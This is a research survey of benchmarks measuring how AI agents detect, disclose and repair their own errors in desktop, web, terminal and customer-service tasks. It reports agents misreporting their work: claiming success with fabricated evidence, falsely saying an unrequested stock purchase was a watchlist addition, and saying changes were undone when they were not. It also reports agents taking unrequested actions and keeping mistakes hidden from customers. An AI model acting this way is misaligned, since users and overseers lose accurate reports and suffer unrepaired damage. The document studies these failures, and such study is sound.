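In October 2026, *When to Intervene?* introduced ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 performed tasks on websites.

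In one web task, an agent looking up a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed the airport code there at step 4. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. In each such case, the annotators recorded where the error began, where the agent first showed that it had noticed, and where it recovered.

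For each error, they also wrote down what observable state would count as recovery, meaning that the error, or the obstacle it had created, was gone. An agent could reach that state by undoing the error or by finding another valid way to continue. Several failed repairs in a row counted as part of one error, but an error that came back after a successful repair counted as a new one.

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and relabelled it together. They could see the models' labels while checking, so they may also have missed errors that both models missed.

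### How often and how quickly agents recovered

Agents recovered from 659 of the 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 web errors (32.8%). The difference doesn't show that recovery is harder on websites, because the web agent used a different model and harness. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so annotators could credit only recoveries that appeared in the text and may have missed others.

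The median recovery took two steps for desktop errors and three for web errors. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step. Of the desktop errors that agents noticed and then fixed, 73.3% were fixed within two more steps. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. These times cover only errors that agents fixed, so a user cannot rely on them to decide how long to wait for an agent to fix a remaining error. The researchers also used the labels to train ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will fix an error unaided.

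In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, and then choose the right product.

### Fewer errors and better recovery

The desktop runs allow a comparison between models, because all three attempted nearly the same tasks.

| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Recovery rate | Unresolved errors per run |
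|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors and recovered from 268, which left 320 unresolved, or 1.05 per run. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 and recovered from 226, which left 117 unresolved, or 0.35 per run. If Sonnet 4.5 had recovered at the older model's rate, it would have left about 0.55 unresolved errors per run. Making fewer errors therefore accounts for the fall from 1.05 to 0.55, and better recovery accounts for the further fall to 0.35.

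Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer unresolved.

On tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5, so task difficulty does not explain the gap between the two Claude models. The median recovery took two steps for each model, which means Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than 3.7 Sonnet but not typically faster.

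Recovery also varied a great deal from task to task. Among tasks where all three models made errors and at least one model fixed all of its own, all three fixed all of their errors on only 7.8%, and just one did on 52.9%. Chance may explain much of this variation, since the dataset has at most one run per model on each task.

The comparison is probably biased in favour of the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the researchers dropped runs with incomplete or inconsistent labels. This removed 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 360 runs but only 21 of Sonnet 4.5's. If messy runs are harder to label, the table understates how many errors Claude 3.7 Sonnet made.

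An error can go unresolved without causing lasting damage. For example, an agent that misreads a request and gives up, or keeps clicking a button that does nothing, changes nothing the user needs to repair. Some recovered errors do leave damage, because annotators also counted an error as recovered when the agent found another valid way to continue. Enabling roaming on the right phone line, for example, could count as recovery even if the wrong line stayed changed. The last column of the table therefore does not measure *D* in the damage formula. Measuring *D* would require comparing files and settings before and after each run.

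### Recovery from visible errors in coding

Studies of programming agents report higher recovery rates. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 tasks. In runs that passed, agents made 2.09 errors on average and recovered from 95.0% of them. In runs that failed, they made 2.71 errors on average and recovered from 73.5%. Snorkel AI concludes that successful runs differ from failed ones in how agents recover from errors rather than in whether they avoid them.

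The company offers AI developers datasets and practice environments, so it has a commercial interest in presenting recovery as a skill worth training. A language model assigned the labels. The conclusion also holds only for comparisons between passed and failed runs. The number of errors matters a good deal in comparisons between models, as in *LH-Bench* (2026), which asked agents to turn visual designs into working web pages.

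| Source | Agent | Errors per run | Recovery rate | Unresolved errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Snorkel AI | Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Snorkel AI | Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |
| *LH-Bench* | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 4.75 | 71.1% | 1.4 |
| *LH-Bench* | Codex (GPT-5.2) | 8.0 | 74.0% | 2.1 |
| *LH-Bench* | Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5.5 | 63.6% | 2.0 |

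Codex had the highest recovery rate of the three web-page agents but left the most errors unresolved because it made so many. Qwen 3 Coder recovered almost as often as Claude Opus 4.5 but left nearly twice as many errors unresolved.

Recovery rates varied widely by type of error. In the *LH-Bench* runs, agents fixed all 11 failures to build the program and 30 of 33 syntax errors. For both types, the software usually reports what is wrong and where. Agents fixed only one of six configuration errors, which gave less specific signals. In Snorkel AI's data, agents recovered 96% of the time when a file could not run for lack of permission, which one standard command fixes, but only 16% of the time when the system could not find a server's address.

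Better information can also help agents recover from less clear errors. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tested agents on business software with and without the relevant documentation. Recovery from wrong parameters was 21.3 percentage points higher with the documentation, and recovery from faulty reasoning was 20.8 points higher. Agents that left out part of a task never recovered, with or without documentation. This is to be expected of a silent error, since a step the agent never attempts cannot produce an error message.

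Some of the errors in these counts, such as those caused by a server being down, were not the agent's mistakes. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) points out that a programming agent may also make a command fail on purpose, to reproduce a bug or test a hypothesis. If annotators count that failure as an error and the next command as a recovery, the recovery rate rises even though the agent made no mistake. Labels for bad recovery can also be broad. The "loop" category in *DeployBench* (2026) includes both repeating a failed command without meaningful change and repeatedly checking on a slow command, although such checking may be reasonable.

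### Silent errors in terminal work

Annotators can overlook a silent error for the same reason an agent does. Such errors usually go unrepaired, so missing them inflates the measured recovery rate. If ReInBench's annotators had missed one unrepaired desktop error for every ten errors they recorded, the true recovery rate would be about 50% instead of 54.8%.

One way to find silent errors is to work backwards from failed runs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that typed commands into a terminal. They examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run before finalizing its labels.

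In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a project.

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which led to the failure; "lock-in", their term for the point after which the agent made no successful correction; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. In half of the runs, at most one step separated the decisive error from lock-in, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

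The annotators assigned these labels in hindsight, and lock-in means only that they saw no later recovery, so a more capable agent might still have saved some of the runs. Still, the order of events suggests that error messages often come too late. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified partial runs by whether they had already passed lock-in. It identified 18.2% of the runs past lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Many of these errors become visible only when someone compares the agent's work with the request.

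Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which included a recovery from at least one error. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it. However, they counted only responses made before lock-in. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond, while in many failed runs the first signal came too late for a response to count.

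Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In another 24%, the agent failed to locate the error and mostly tried to repair the wrong problem. These runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after lock-in.

Agents were also often poor at disclosing their failures. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, so a user who relied on its final report would not learn that anything needed repair. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to a failure and not its cause.

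### Changes across model generations

Older agents often got stuck repeating an action that had already failed. In a 2025 count of failed runs on METR's software tasks, this was the main problem in 12 of 31 runs by a GPT-4 agent, but only 2 of 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. However, o1 abandoned its task too soon in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, which may explain some of the change.

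Agents also got stuck in loops of failed edits. SWE-agent, a 2024 program that lets a language model search and edit code, blocked edits that would have introduced major errors such as broken syntax. Blocked edits wasted time but left the file unchanged, and an edit that succeeded could still be the wrong fix. With GPT-4 Turbo, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) included at least one failed edit. The model's chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% at the start to 57.2% after one failure, probably in part because difficult edits fail more often.

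Newer models rarely fail by getting stuck in loops of failed edits. *RepoLaunch* (2026) attributes under 4% of failures to such loops in tests of models including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in SWE-agent's tests. The tasks were different, and the language model that sorted the failures disagreed with human labels in up to 20% of cases, but the drop is large enough that some of it is probably real. In 5.9% of the failures on Linux, the agent had broken a feature that worked before. This is closer to lasting damage than a loop is, because the broken feature stays in the code unless someone tests it.

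*SWE-EVO* (2025) also found more looping in o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than in newer models. Some models still loop, however. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, and another did so in 28.9%.

*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models in any of these studies, which performed missions modelled on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The researchers looked for the first error in each of 900 runs by six models and found an error in 565 of them. They counted an agent as recovered if it was making progress again within ten decisions. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 65.7% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.3%. The other four models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, recovered in 21.6–25.6%.

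GPT-6 Astra's rate is almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on desktop tasks, but the two numbers measure different things. Most errors in the game concerned the direction, size or timing of a movement, such as turning too late and leaving the road. The next screenshot usually shows the result, and the agent can often steer back. A few errors could not be undone because a car driven into deep water sinks.

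The two GPT-6 models completed almost the same share of the missions, 66.4% for Astra and 66.0% for Sol, despite the gap in recovery. Sol may have made fewer errors, or it may have needed more than ten decisions to correct them.

### Whether recovery causes success

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Partial recovery may not have helped because one remaining error can be enough to block a task. But runs with partial recovery also contain at least two errors, so they are likely to be on harder tasks.

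Difficulty could even produce the whole pattern. Suppose every run contains one error, half the runs are on easy tasks, and agents fix 80% of errors on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. Suppose also that they complete 73% of easy tasks and 7% of hard ones, whether or not they fix the error. Completion would then be about 60% in runs with a recovery and 20% in the rest, even though recovery had no effect on completion. Recovery must have some effect in reality, because an agent that never leaves the wrong form cannot submit the right one, but the figures don't show how much.

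The same problem affects the evidence that agents learn from their repairs. *When to Intervene?* paired each error that an agent had fixed with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. When they recovered from the later error in a same-type pair, that recovery took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases.

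The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possibility is that some types of error are easy to fix every time. A run with five errors of one type, each fixed before the next began, contributes ten pairs, so a few repetitive runs could strongly affect the result. A stronger test would compare recovery from later errors of the same type after a successful repair and after a failed one. The recovery rate for errors of a different type was slightly below the dataset's overall rate of 51.7%, so there is no sign that recovery generally improves during a run.

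Researchers can remove much of the effect of task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs on the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) includes 9,374 runs by 19 programming agents on the same 500 tasks, which allow this comparison. However, the agents may still make different mistakes on the same task.

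## Experiments that resume tool-calling agents from a saved mistake

Resuming every agent from the same checkpoint makes recovery rates comparable, because all the agents face the same mistake in the same state. In November 2026, Dokme and colleagues did this with SecondChance for tool-calling agents, like the customer-service agent in the roaming example.

### Building the checkpoints

Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from three existing test suites, producing 4,568 runs. Some tasks came from the simulated phone company in τ²-bench and from a simulated bank. Others came from BFCL, which gives an agent a scripted series of requests that change stored data, and from AppWorld, where agents act in simulated personal apps. All the mistakes arose during these runs, whereas *UndoBench* deliberately drops confirmations.

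A program compared each run's changes with the task's reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors, in both successful and failed runs. The researchers then selected candidates using a fixed procedure to balance kinds of error and model sizes. A departure from the reference may be a valid alternative, so an AI system scanned the selected cases for doubtful ones, and 27 of those kept in the dataset were reviewed individually. This produced 129 checkpoints: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. Each contains one detected error that still needs repair.

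Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether the error at each checkpoint could be fixed. For 57 checkpoints, they reversed the error with a series of permitted actions. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available operation could reverse it. For the remaining 57, they could not determine whether the error was fixable.

They then resumed 12 models from the checkpoints: the ten open-weight models, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, which they did not test on AppWorld. Each model continued from each checkpoint once at each of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

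### One mistake at four levels of help

Suppose the saved mistake is a tool call that enabled roaming on the wrong phone line. The history contains the customer's request, the tool call and the tool's success message. An unaided agent receives only this history and continues the conversation.

At the second level, the agent also reads the sentence "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." The third level adds the name of the call, its arguments and its position, such as message 50, but the agent must still work out that the line was wrong. The fourth level adds a repair plan that describes the error and what it changed, gives a tested way to undo it if one exists, and instructs the agent to explain the error and ask the customer before correcting it.

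The scoring starts with the records. A run fails if the agent made a change without the consent that company policy requires, if roaming is still on for the wrong line at the end, or if the agent's final report contradicts the records. For conversations that pass these checks, a language model, Qwen3-235B, judges whether the agent told the customer about the mistake, made false claims or changed protected data without permission, and whether the customer got what they wanted. It isn't told which model it is judging, which matters because Qwen3-235B is also one of the 12 models tested. Two of the researchers independently checked ten conversations and agreed with all 60 of the judge's answers.

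A complete recovery must pass all these checks and the task's original test. An agent that fixes the line but cannot finish the request gets partial credit, called "correction only", if it acknowledges the unfinished work or transfers the customer to a human. BFCL and AppWorld have no simulated customer, so a complete recovery there requires only a lasting correction, intact protected data and a finished task.

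The agent must tell the customer about the mistake, but it doesn't have to ask before fixing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol resumed from one τ²-bench checkpoint knowing where the error was, it fixed the error and then reported it, which took 14 model calls. When it had a plan, it asked the customer first and needed 18 calls.

### How often the agents recovered

The table covers the 75 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints. All 12 models attempted the full set except Gemma-4-31B, which attempted 74. The table shows how many runs ended with the error corrected and how many were complete recoveries.

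| Model | Corrected, unaided | Complete, unaided | Corrected, with plan | Complete, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 12 | 32 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
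| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a plan. The other 11 models together completed three of 824 unaided.

These rates are far below the 33–95% that studies of ordinary runs reported, partly because the errors were different. ReInBench counted slips such as clicking the wrong field, which are often visible on the next screen, whereas every SecondChance error had changed stored data, usually without an error message. The rates may also be low because many SecondChance errors have no fix. On the 37 checkpoints in the table with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 81% of the errors with a plan and completed 54% of the recoveries, but six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%.

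Telling a model that it had made a mistake, or where the mistake was, barely helped. Across all three environments, agents corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs without help, 33 with a notice, 33 with the location and 151 with a plan. GPT-6.1 Sol was a partial exception, since its corrections in τ²-bench rose from 9 of 38 without help to 11 with a notice, 14 with the location and 16 with a plan. In BFCL, only the plan made a difference for this model.

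Telling the agent where the mistake was helped less than in the puzzle experiments, probably because the agent also had to work out what was wrong with the call, what the old value was and which tool could restore it. The plan supplied much of this at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered most.

A further test on 18 BFCL checkpoints listed the exact corrective calls, which the ordinary plan did not. The ten open-weight models corrected 74 of 180 errors, up from 48 with the ordinary plan, so they left most errors in place even when they could have copied the solution. Complete recoveries rose only from 27 to 33.

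The same models completed 83 of the 180 tasks when the harness corrected the error for them and 64 when they started clean, though the difference could be chance. Most of the tasks were therefore too hard for these models even without an error to repair, which keeps the rate of complete recovery low even for an agent that is good at undoing mistakes.

### Passing the test with the error in place

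In AppWorld, agents passed the task's test in 84 continuations but left the original error in place in 40 of them. The gap between passing and correcting the error was wider in τ²-bench, where unaided agents passed 36 runs but made only nine verified corrections, so at least 27 passing runs had none.

On BFCL, by contrast, every continuation that passed its test was also a complete recovery, probably because the test compares the stored data with the expected data after each request. How much damage goes undetected in passing continuations therefore depends partly on how much of the final state the test checks.

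Agents also sometimes undo a correction before the run ends. Agents with a plan later undid 13 of 84 corrections in BFCL, 4 of 58 in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. Ten of the BFCL cases involved open-weight models, and in all ten the agent had taken actions the user had not requested. When the harness supplied the correction instead, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with the error back in place.

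### Telling the user

GPT-6.1 Sol differs from the other models more in how often it discloses a mistake than in how often it repairs one. In τ²-bench runs where the models were not given a plan, it told the customer about the mistake 74% of the time, while no other model did so more than 6% of the time. These figures cover the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix and combine the three levels of help below the plan.

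At two of those levels, the prompt told the agent that it had made a mistake, so 74% overstates the evidence for unprompted disclosure. This also makes the other models' results worse, because they kept silent about mistakes that the experimenters had pointed out.

When a plan told agents to explain the error, six models told the customer about it in more than 60% of runs, so the silence was not due to an inability to write an admission. Some of these models rarely followed the admission with a repair. gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of runs and corrected it in none, while Qwen3-4B acknowledged it in 67% and corrected it in 17%. An honest admission is still useful, because the customer can ask a person to fix the line. But the measure also counts messages saying that the change "has been undone", even if it hasn't.

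No human validated this measure, and it can miss disclosures. It recorded an acknowledgement in one of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 18 runs with a plan (6%), yet two of the 18 counted as complete recoveries, which require disclosure. Errors of this size could not explain the gap between 6% and 74%.

Some agents left the error uncorrected and made another change to the affected record, such as enabling roaming on the same line again or buying data for it. This happened in 26% of gpt-oss-20b's τ²-bench runs and 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in none of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each further change was a mistake, but buying data the customer had not asked for would add a charge on top of the original damage.

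The timing of disclosure also matters. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times from each of the 18 checkpoints, for 54 runs at each level of help. They also rescored the results under a stricter rule that required the agent to explain the mistake and get the customer's agreement first.

| Help | Corrected | Complete recovery | Complete recovery with prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 20 | 9 |
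| Notice | 33 | 27 | 7 |
| Location | 38 | 32 | 2 |
| Plan | 49 | 44 | 43 |

Giving the agent the location of the mistake helped a great deal under the ordinary rule. Under the stricter rule, it made the result worse than giving no help, because the agent usually fixed the mistake at once and told the customer afterwards. The plan restored the score because it included an instruction to ask the customer first.

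Dokme and colleagues don't require the agent to ask the customer before undoing the mistaken change, because asking adds an exchange and the customer never agreed to the change. But if someone has started using the other line, switching roaming off without warning could cut their connection.

### Stronger, newer and larger models

The three-sample runs also included GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Unaided, it passed the τ²-bench task test in 36 of 54 runs but never corrected the error, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 50 and corrected the error in 27. GPT-5.5 corrected only one error when told where the error was, but it corrected 29 when given a plan, so it could carry out many of the repairs once it knew what they were.

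GPT-6.1 Sol's lead was smaller in BFCL. With a plan, it corrected 42 errors in 57 runs, while the open-weight Gemma-4-31B corrected 33. But Gemma more often finished the whole series of requests correctly, with 28 recoveries compared with 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Larger open-weight models did not always recover more often. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have far fewer parameters than Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B, but with a plan they completed more recoveries in every environment. These two smaller models come from newer model families, which may matter more than size. The settings also affect the comparison, because the researchers ran a compressed version of Qwen3-235B, switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models and used low reasoning effort for the gpt-oss models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. More reasoning might have changed how the models ranked.

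The models differed much more in calls per recovery than in calls per run. On the τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, a typical run with a plan took 7 to 12 calls, depending on the model. Dividing a model's total calls by its number of complete recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27 for Gemma-4-31B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B, which almost always failed.

### Mistakes with no way back

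To see when repair became impossible, Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the BFCL source runs state by state. In nine, they found that the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so noticing the mistake sooner would not have helped. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. They could not settle the question for the other seven.

In one of the nine, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had added the stock to the watchlist. The simulated broker can mark an order as cancelled but cannot delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so no sequence of actions could restore the original records.

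This is a strict meaning of "impossible". A real customer might be satisfied if the agent cancelled the order before it went through, even though the cancelled order would stay in the account's history. In the terms used earlier, such a mistake may be compensatable but not reversible. Exact restoration was impossible in the 15 proven cases, but an agent may still be able to do something useful in some of them.

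No agent corrected any of the 15 errors proved unfixable, as expected if the proofs are right. Agents corrected only four of the 57 errors with neither a proof nor a demonstrated fix, so many of those may also be unfixable. Twelve of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix were never corrected by any model at any level of help. Deleted records were especially hard to restore. In AppWorld, agents with a plan did so in only 2 of 60 runs, although the researchers had shown that a fix existed.

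### How far the results generalize

The 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix all come from 14 phone-company tasks, and 17 of these checkpoints involve an action on the wrong entity, such as the wrong phone line. The disclosure result therefore mostly concerns one kind of mistake in one simulated company. The main study also ran each model only once at each level of help for each checkpoint, so a difference of two or three recoveries between models means little.

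Most agents continued from another model's history, which the prompt presented as their own. This makes the comparison fair, but GPT-6.1 Sol might never have made some of these mistakes, and the mistakes it does make might be harder or easier to repair. Its 16% is therefore not an estimate of the recovery rate *r* in the damage formula.

Complete recovery also can't stand in for *r*, because it requires the agent to complete the original task, disclose the mistake and follow company policy. An agent that silently corrected its mistake by switching roaming off on the wrong line would prevent lasting damage but still fail. Correction at the end of the run is a closer measure of *r* for the damage formula, but the unaided average across all models was still only 2%.

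### Starting from failed terminal runs

An earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, started from whole failed attempts instead of single mistakes (Letta, *Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). A weak model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents type commands into a computer terminal. Five stronger models then tried to complete the tasks it had failed, starting from the environment it left behind and a record of what it had done.

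The models succeeded 26.3% of the time on average on the original tasks, and 11.2% of the time when they started from a failed run. Some of this drop may come from selection, because tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. Letta sells systems for managing agents' memory and context, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet was first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but was first in recovery. o4-mini, the weakest of the five from a clean start, recovered much more often than GPT-4.1. The accompanying paper, *Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that resilience to a history of errors is a distinct ability.

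Five models may be too few to support that conclusion. The paper notes that GPT-5 underperformed in the clean-start tests. If the setup there suited it badly, its rise in the ranking could reflect an unusually low starting position as much as a special ability to recover from mistakes.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on part of the same benchmark in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*. They resumed GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from checkpoints in 12 failed terminal runs. At each checkpoint, they tried three recovery strategies eight times each: retrying, verifying the current result and replacing the agent. This made 864 attempts across the three models. They used one trial per strategy to pick the best, then measured its success in separate trials. The success rate was 1.4% for Luna, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol.

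These numbers are a poor measure of recovery ability, because 487 of the attempts failed when the model did not follow the required protocol, and most attempts never reached the task's test. The results are more useful for judging one way researchers score recovery, which is to check whether repeated trials pick the same best strategy. Luna's trials agreed 85.4% of the time, but every agreement was a tie in which all three strategies had failed.

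Xu and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Suppose two strategies of equal cost succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Replacing these with

(1 − *p*₂, 1 − *p*₁)

leaves the pattern of winners and ties exactly the same. For example, strategies that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern as strategies that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. In both cases the first is better by ten points, and only the actual success rate reveals whether recovery usually works.

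### Polluted context

A failed run leaves behind altered files and a history of wrong actions and reasoning. Letta calls the combined effect "context pollution". It separated the effects of the two by giving models different parts of the failed run. Models did worse than from a clean start when they inherited only the environment, worse again when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. Harder tasks could explain the first drop but not the other two, because those comparisons involve the same tasks.

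Failed attempts have a similar effect on reasoning problems that involve no environment. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), leaving them in the prompt lowered accuracy by 10–20%. New solutions stayed closer to the failed ones even when the prompt labelled those as incorrect, which may help explain why a notice did so little in SecondChance. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models but also appeared in frontier models.

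The largest test in which agents continue from an inherited history used ordinary work in progress rather than selected failures. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model began programming tasks and a stronger one took over partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

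| Work done by | Claude pair | GPT-5.6 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Stronger model, given the files and full history | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Stronger model, given the files and the weaker model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Stronger model, given only the files | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |

With the full history, the stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. Without the history, it recovered 64% and 84%. The edited files and the history each did harm, but in different proportions in the two pairs. In the Claude pair, inheriting the files lowered quality by 6.8 percentage points, and adding the history lowered it by another 3.2. In the GPT pair, the files lowered it by 4.0 points and the history by another 12.2.

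A history of good work helped weaker models that took over from stronger ones. Removing it lowered success from 65.6% to 60.9% in the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% in the GPT pair.

For the Claude pair, discarding all of Haiku's work and giving Opus the original task solved more problems than continuing with the full history, and it cost less ($0.90 per task versus $1.61). Restarting works when the harness can restore the original files. If the agent had made a mistaken change to a real customer's account, a restart would not undo it, and clearing the history could remove the only evidence of which line the customer had asked about.

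## Experiments that resume desktop agents from a saved mistake

The prompt of an agent that works through tool calls usually contains a written record of a mistaken call. A desktop agent works from screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Screenshots use so many tokens that the harness often keeps only the most recent ones, so the evidence of an early mistake can disappear while its effects remain in a file or an account. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with this in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, using their OS-RecoveryEval benchmark.

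### How OS-RecoveryEval works

The benchmark uses 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a tax service and a professional network. Six agents attempted every task three times. If an agent failed all three attempts, the researchers kept the failed run that met the most requirements. They kept 619 runs in total.

Ten graduate students then looked for the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have solved the task. They repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contained only one.

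The researchers replayed each run to points 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, skipping any point that came after the run had ended or the error had become obvious. This gave them 2,250 checkpoints. Each agent resumed its own failed runs, once at each of three levels of help:

- With no hint, the prompt told the agent to continue and complete the original task.
- With a notice, the prompt added that an earlier step contained an error that had made the task fail.
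- With a location hint, the prompt also gave the step number, the application and the type of error.

An agent counted as having recovered if a language model, GPT 5.6 Terra, judged that its run met every requirement of the task. In a check of 245 runs, the model passed 29 and human judges also passed 29, but both passed only 22 of the same runs, so small differences in recovery rates mean little.

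### How often agents noticed and recovered

All figures in the table are percentages except the number of checkpoints. Clean-start success covers all 184 tasks.

| Model | Clean-start success | Checkpoints | Noticed, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, notice | Recovered, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0 | 69 | 37.7 | 21.7 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9 | 139 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 41.0 |
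| Kimi-K3 | 66.9 | 175 | 30.9 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 31.4 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1 | 613 | 28.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2 | 571 | 19.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1 | 683 | 20.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Without a hint, agents noticed the mistake in 19.8–37.7% of runs. An agent counted as noticing if it said at some point after resuming that something had gone wrong earlier. When agents resumed immediately after the mistake and did notice it, they took 9 to 42 steps on average to notice it, depending on the model.

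For the three strongest models combined, a notice raised recovery from 18.0% to 24.3%, and a location hint raised it to 36.8%. Two thirds of the total gain came from the extra information in the location hint. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding the mistake is the main obstacle to diagnosing it. Some of the gain may come from naming the type of error, since an agent that reads "fabricated data" learns what is wrong as well as where to look.

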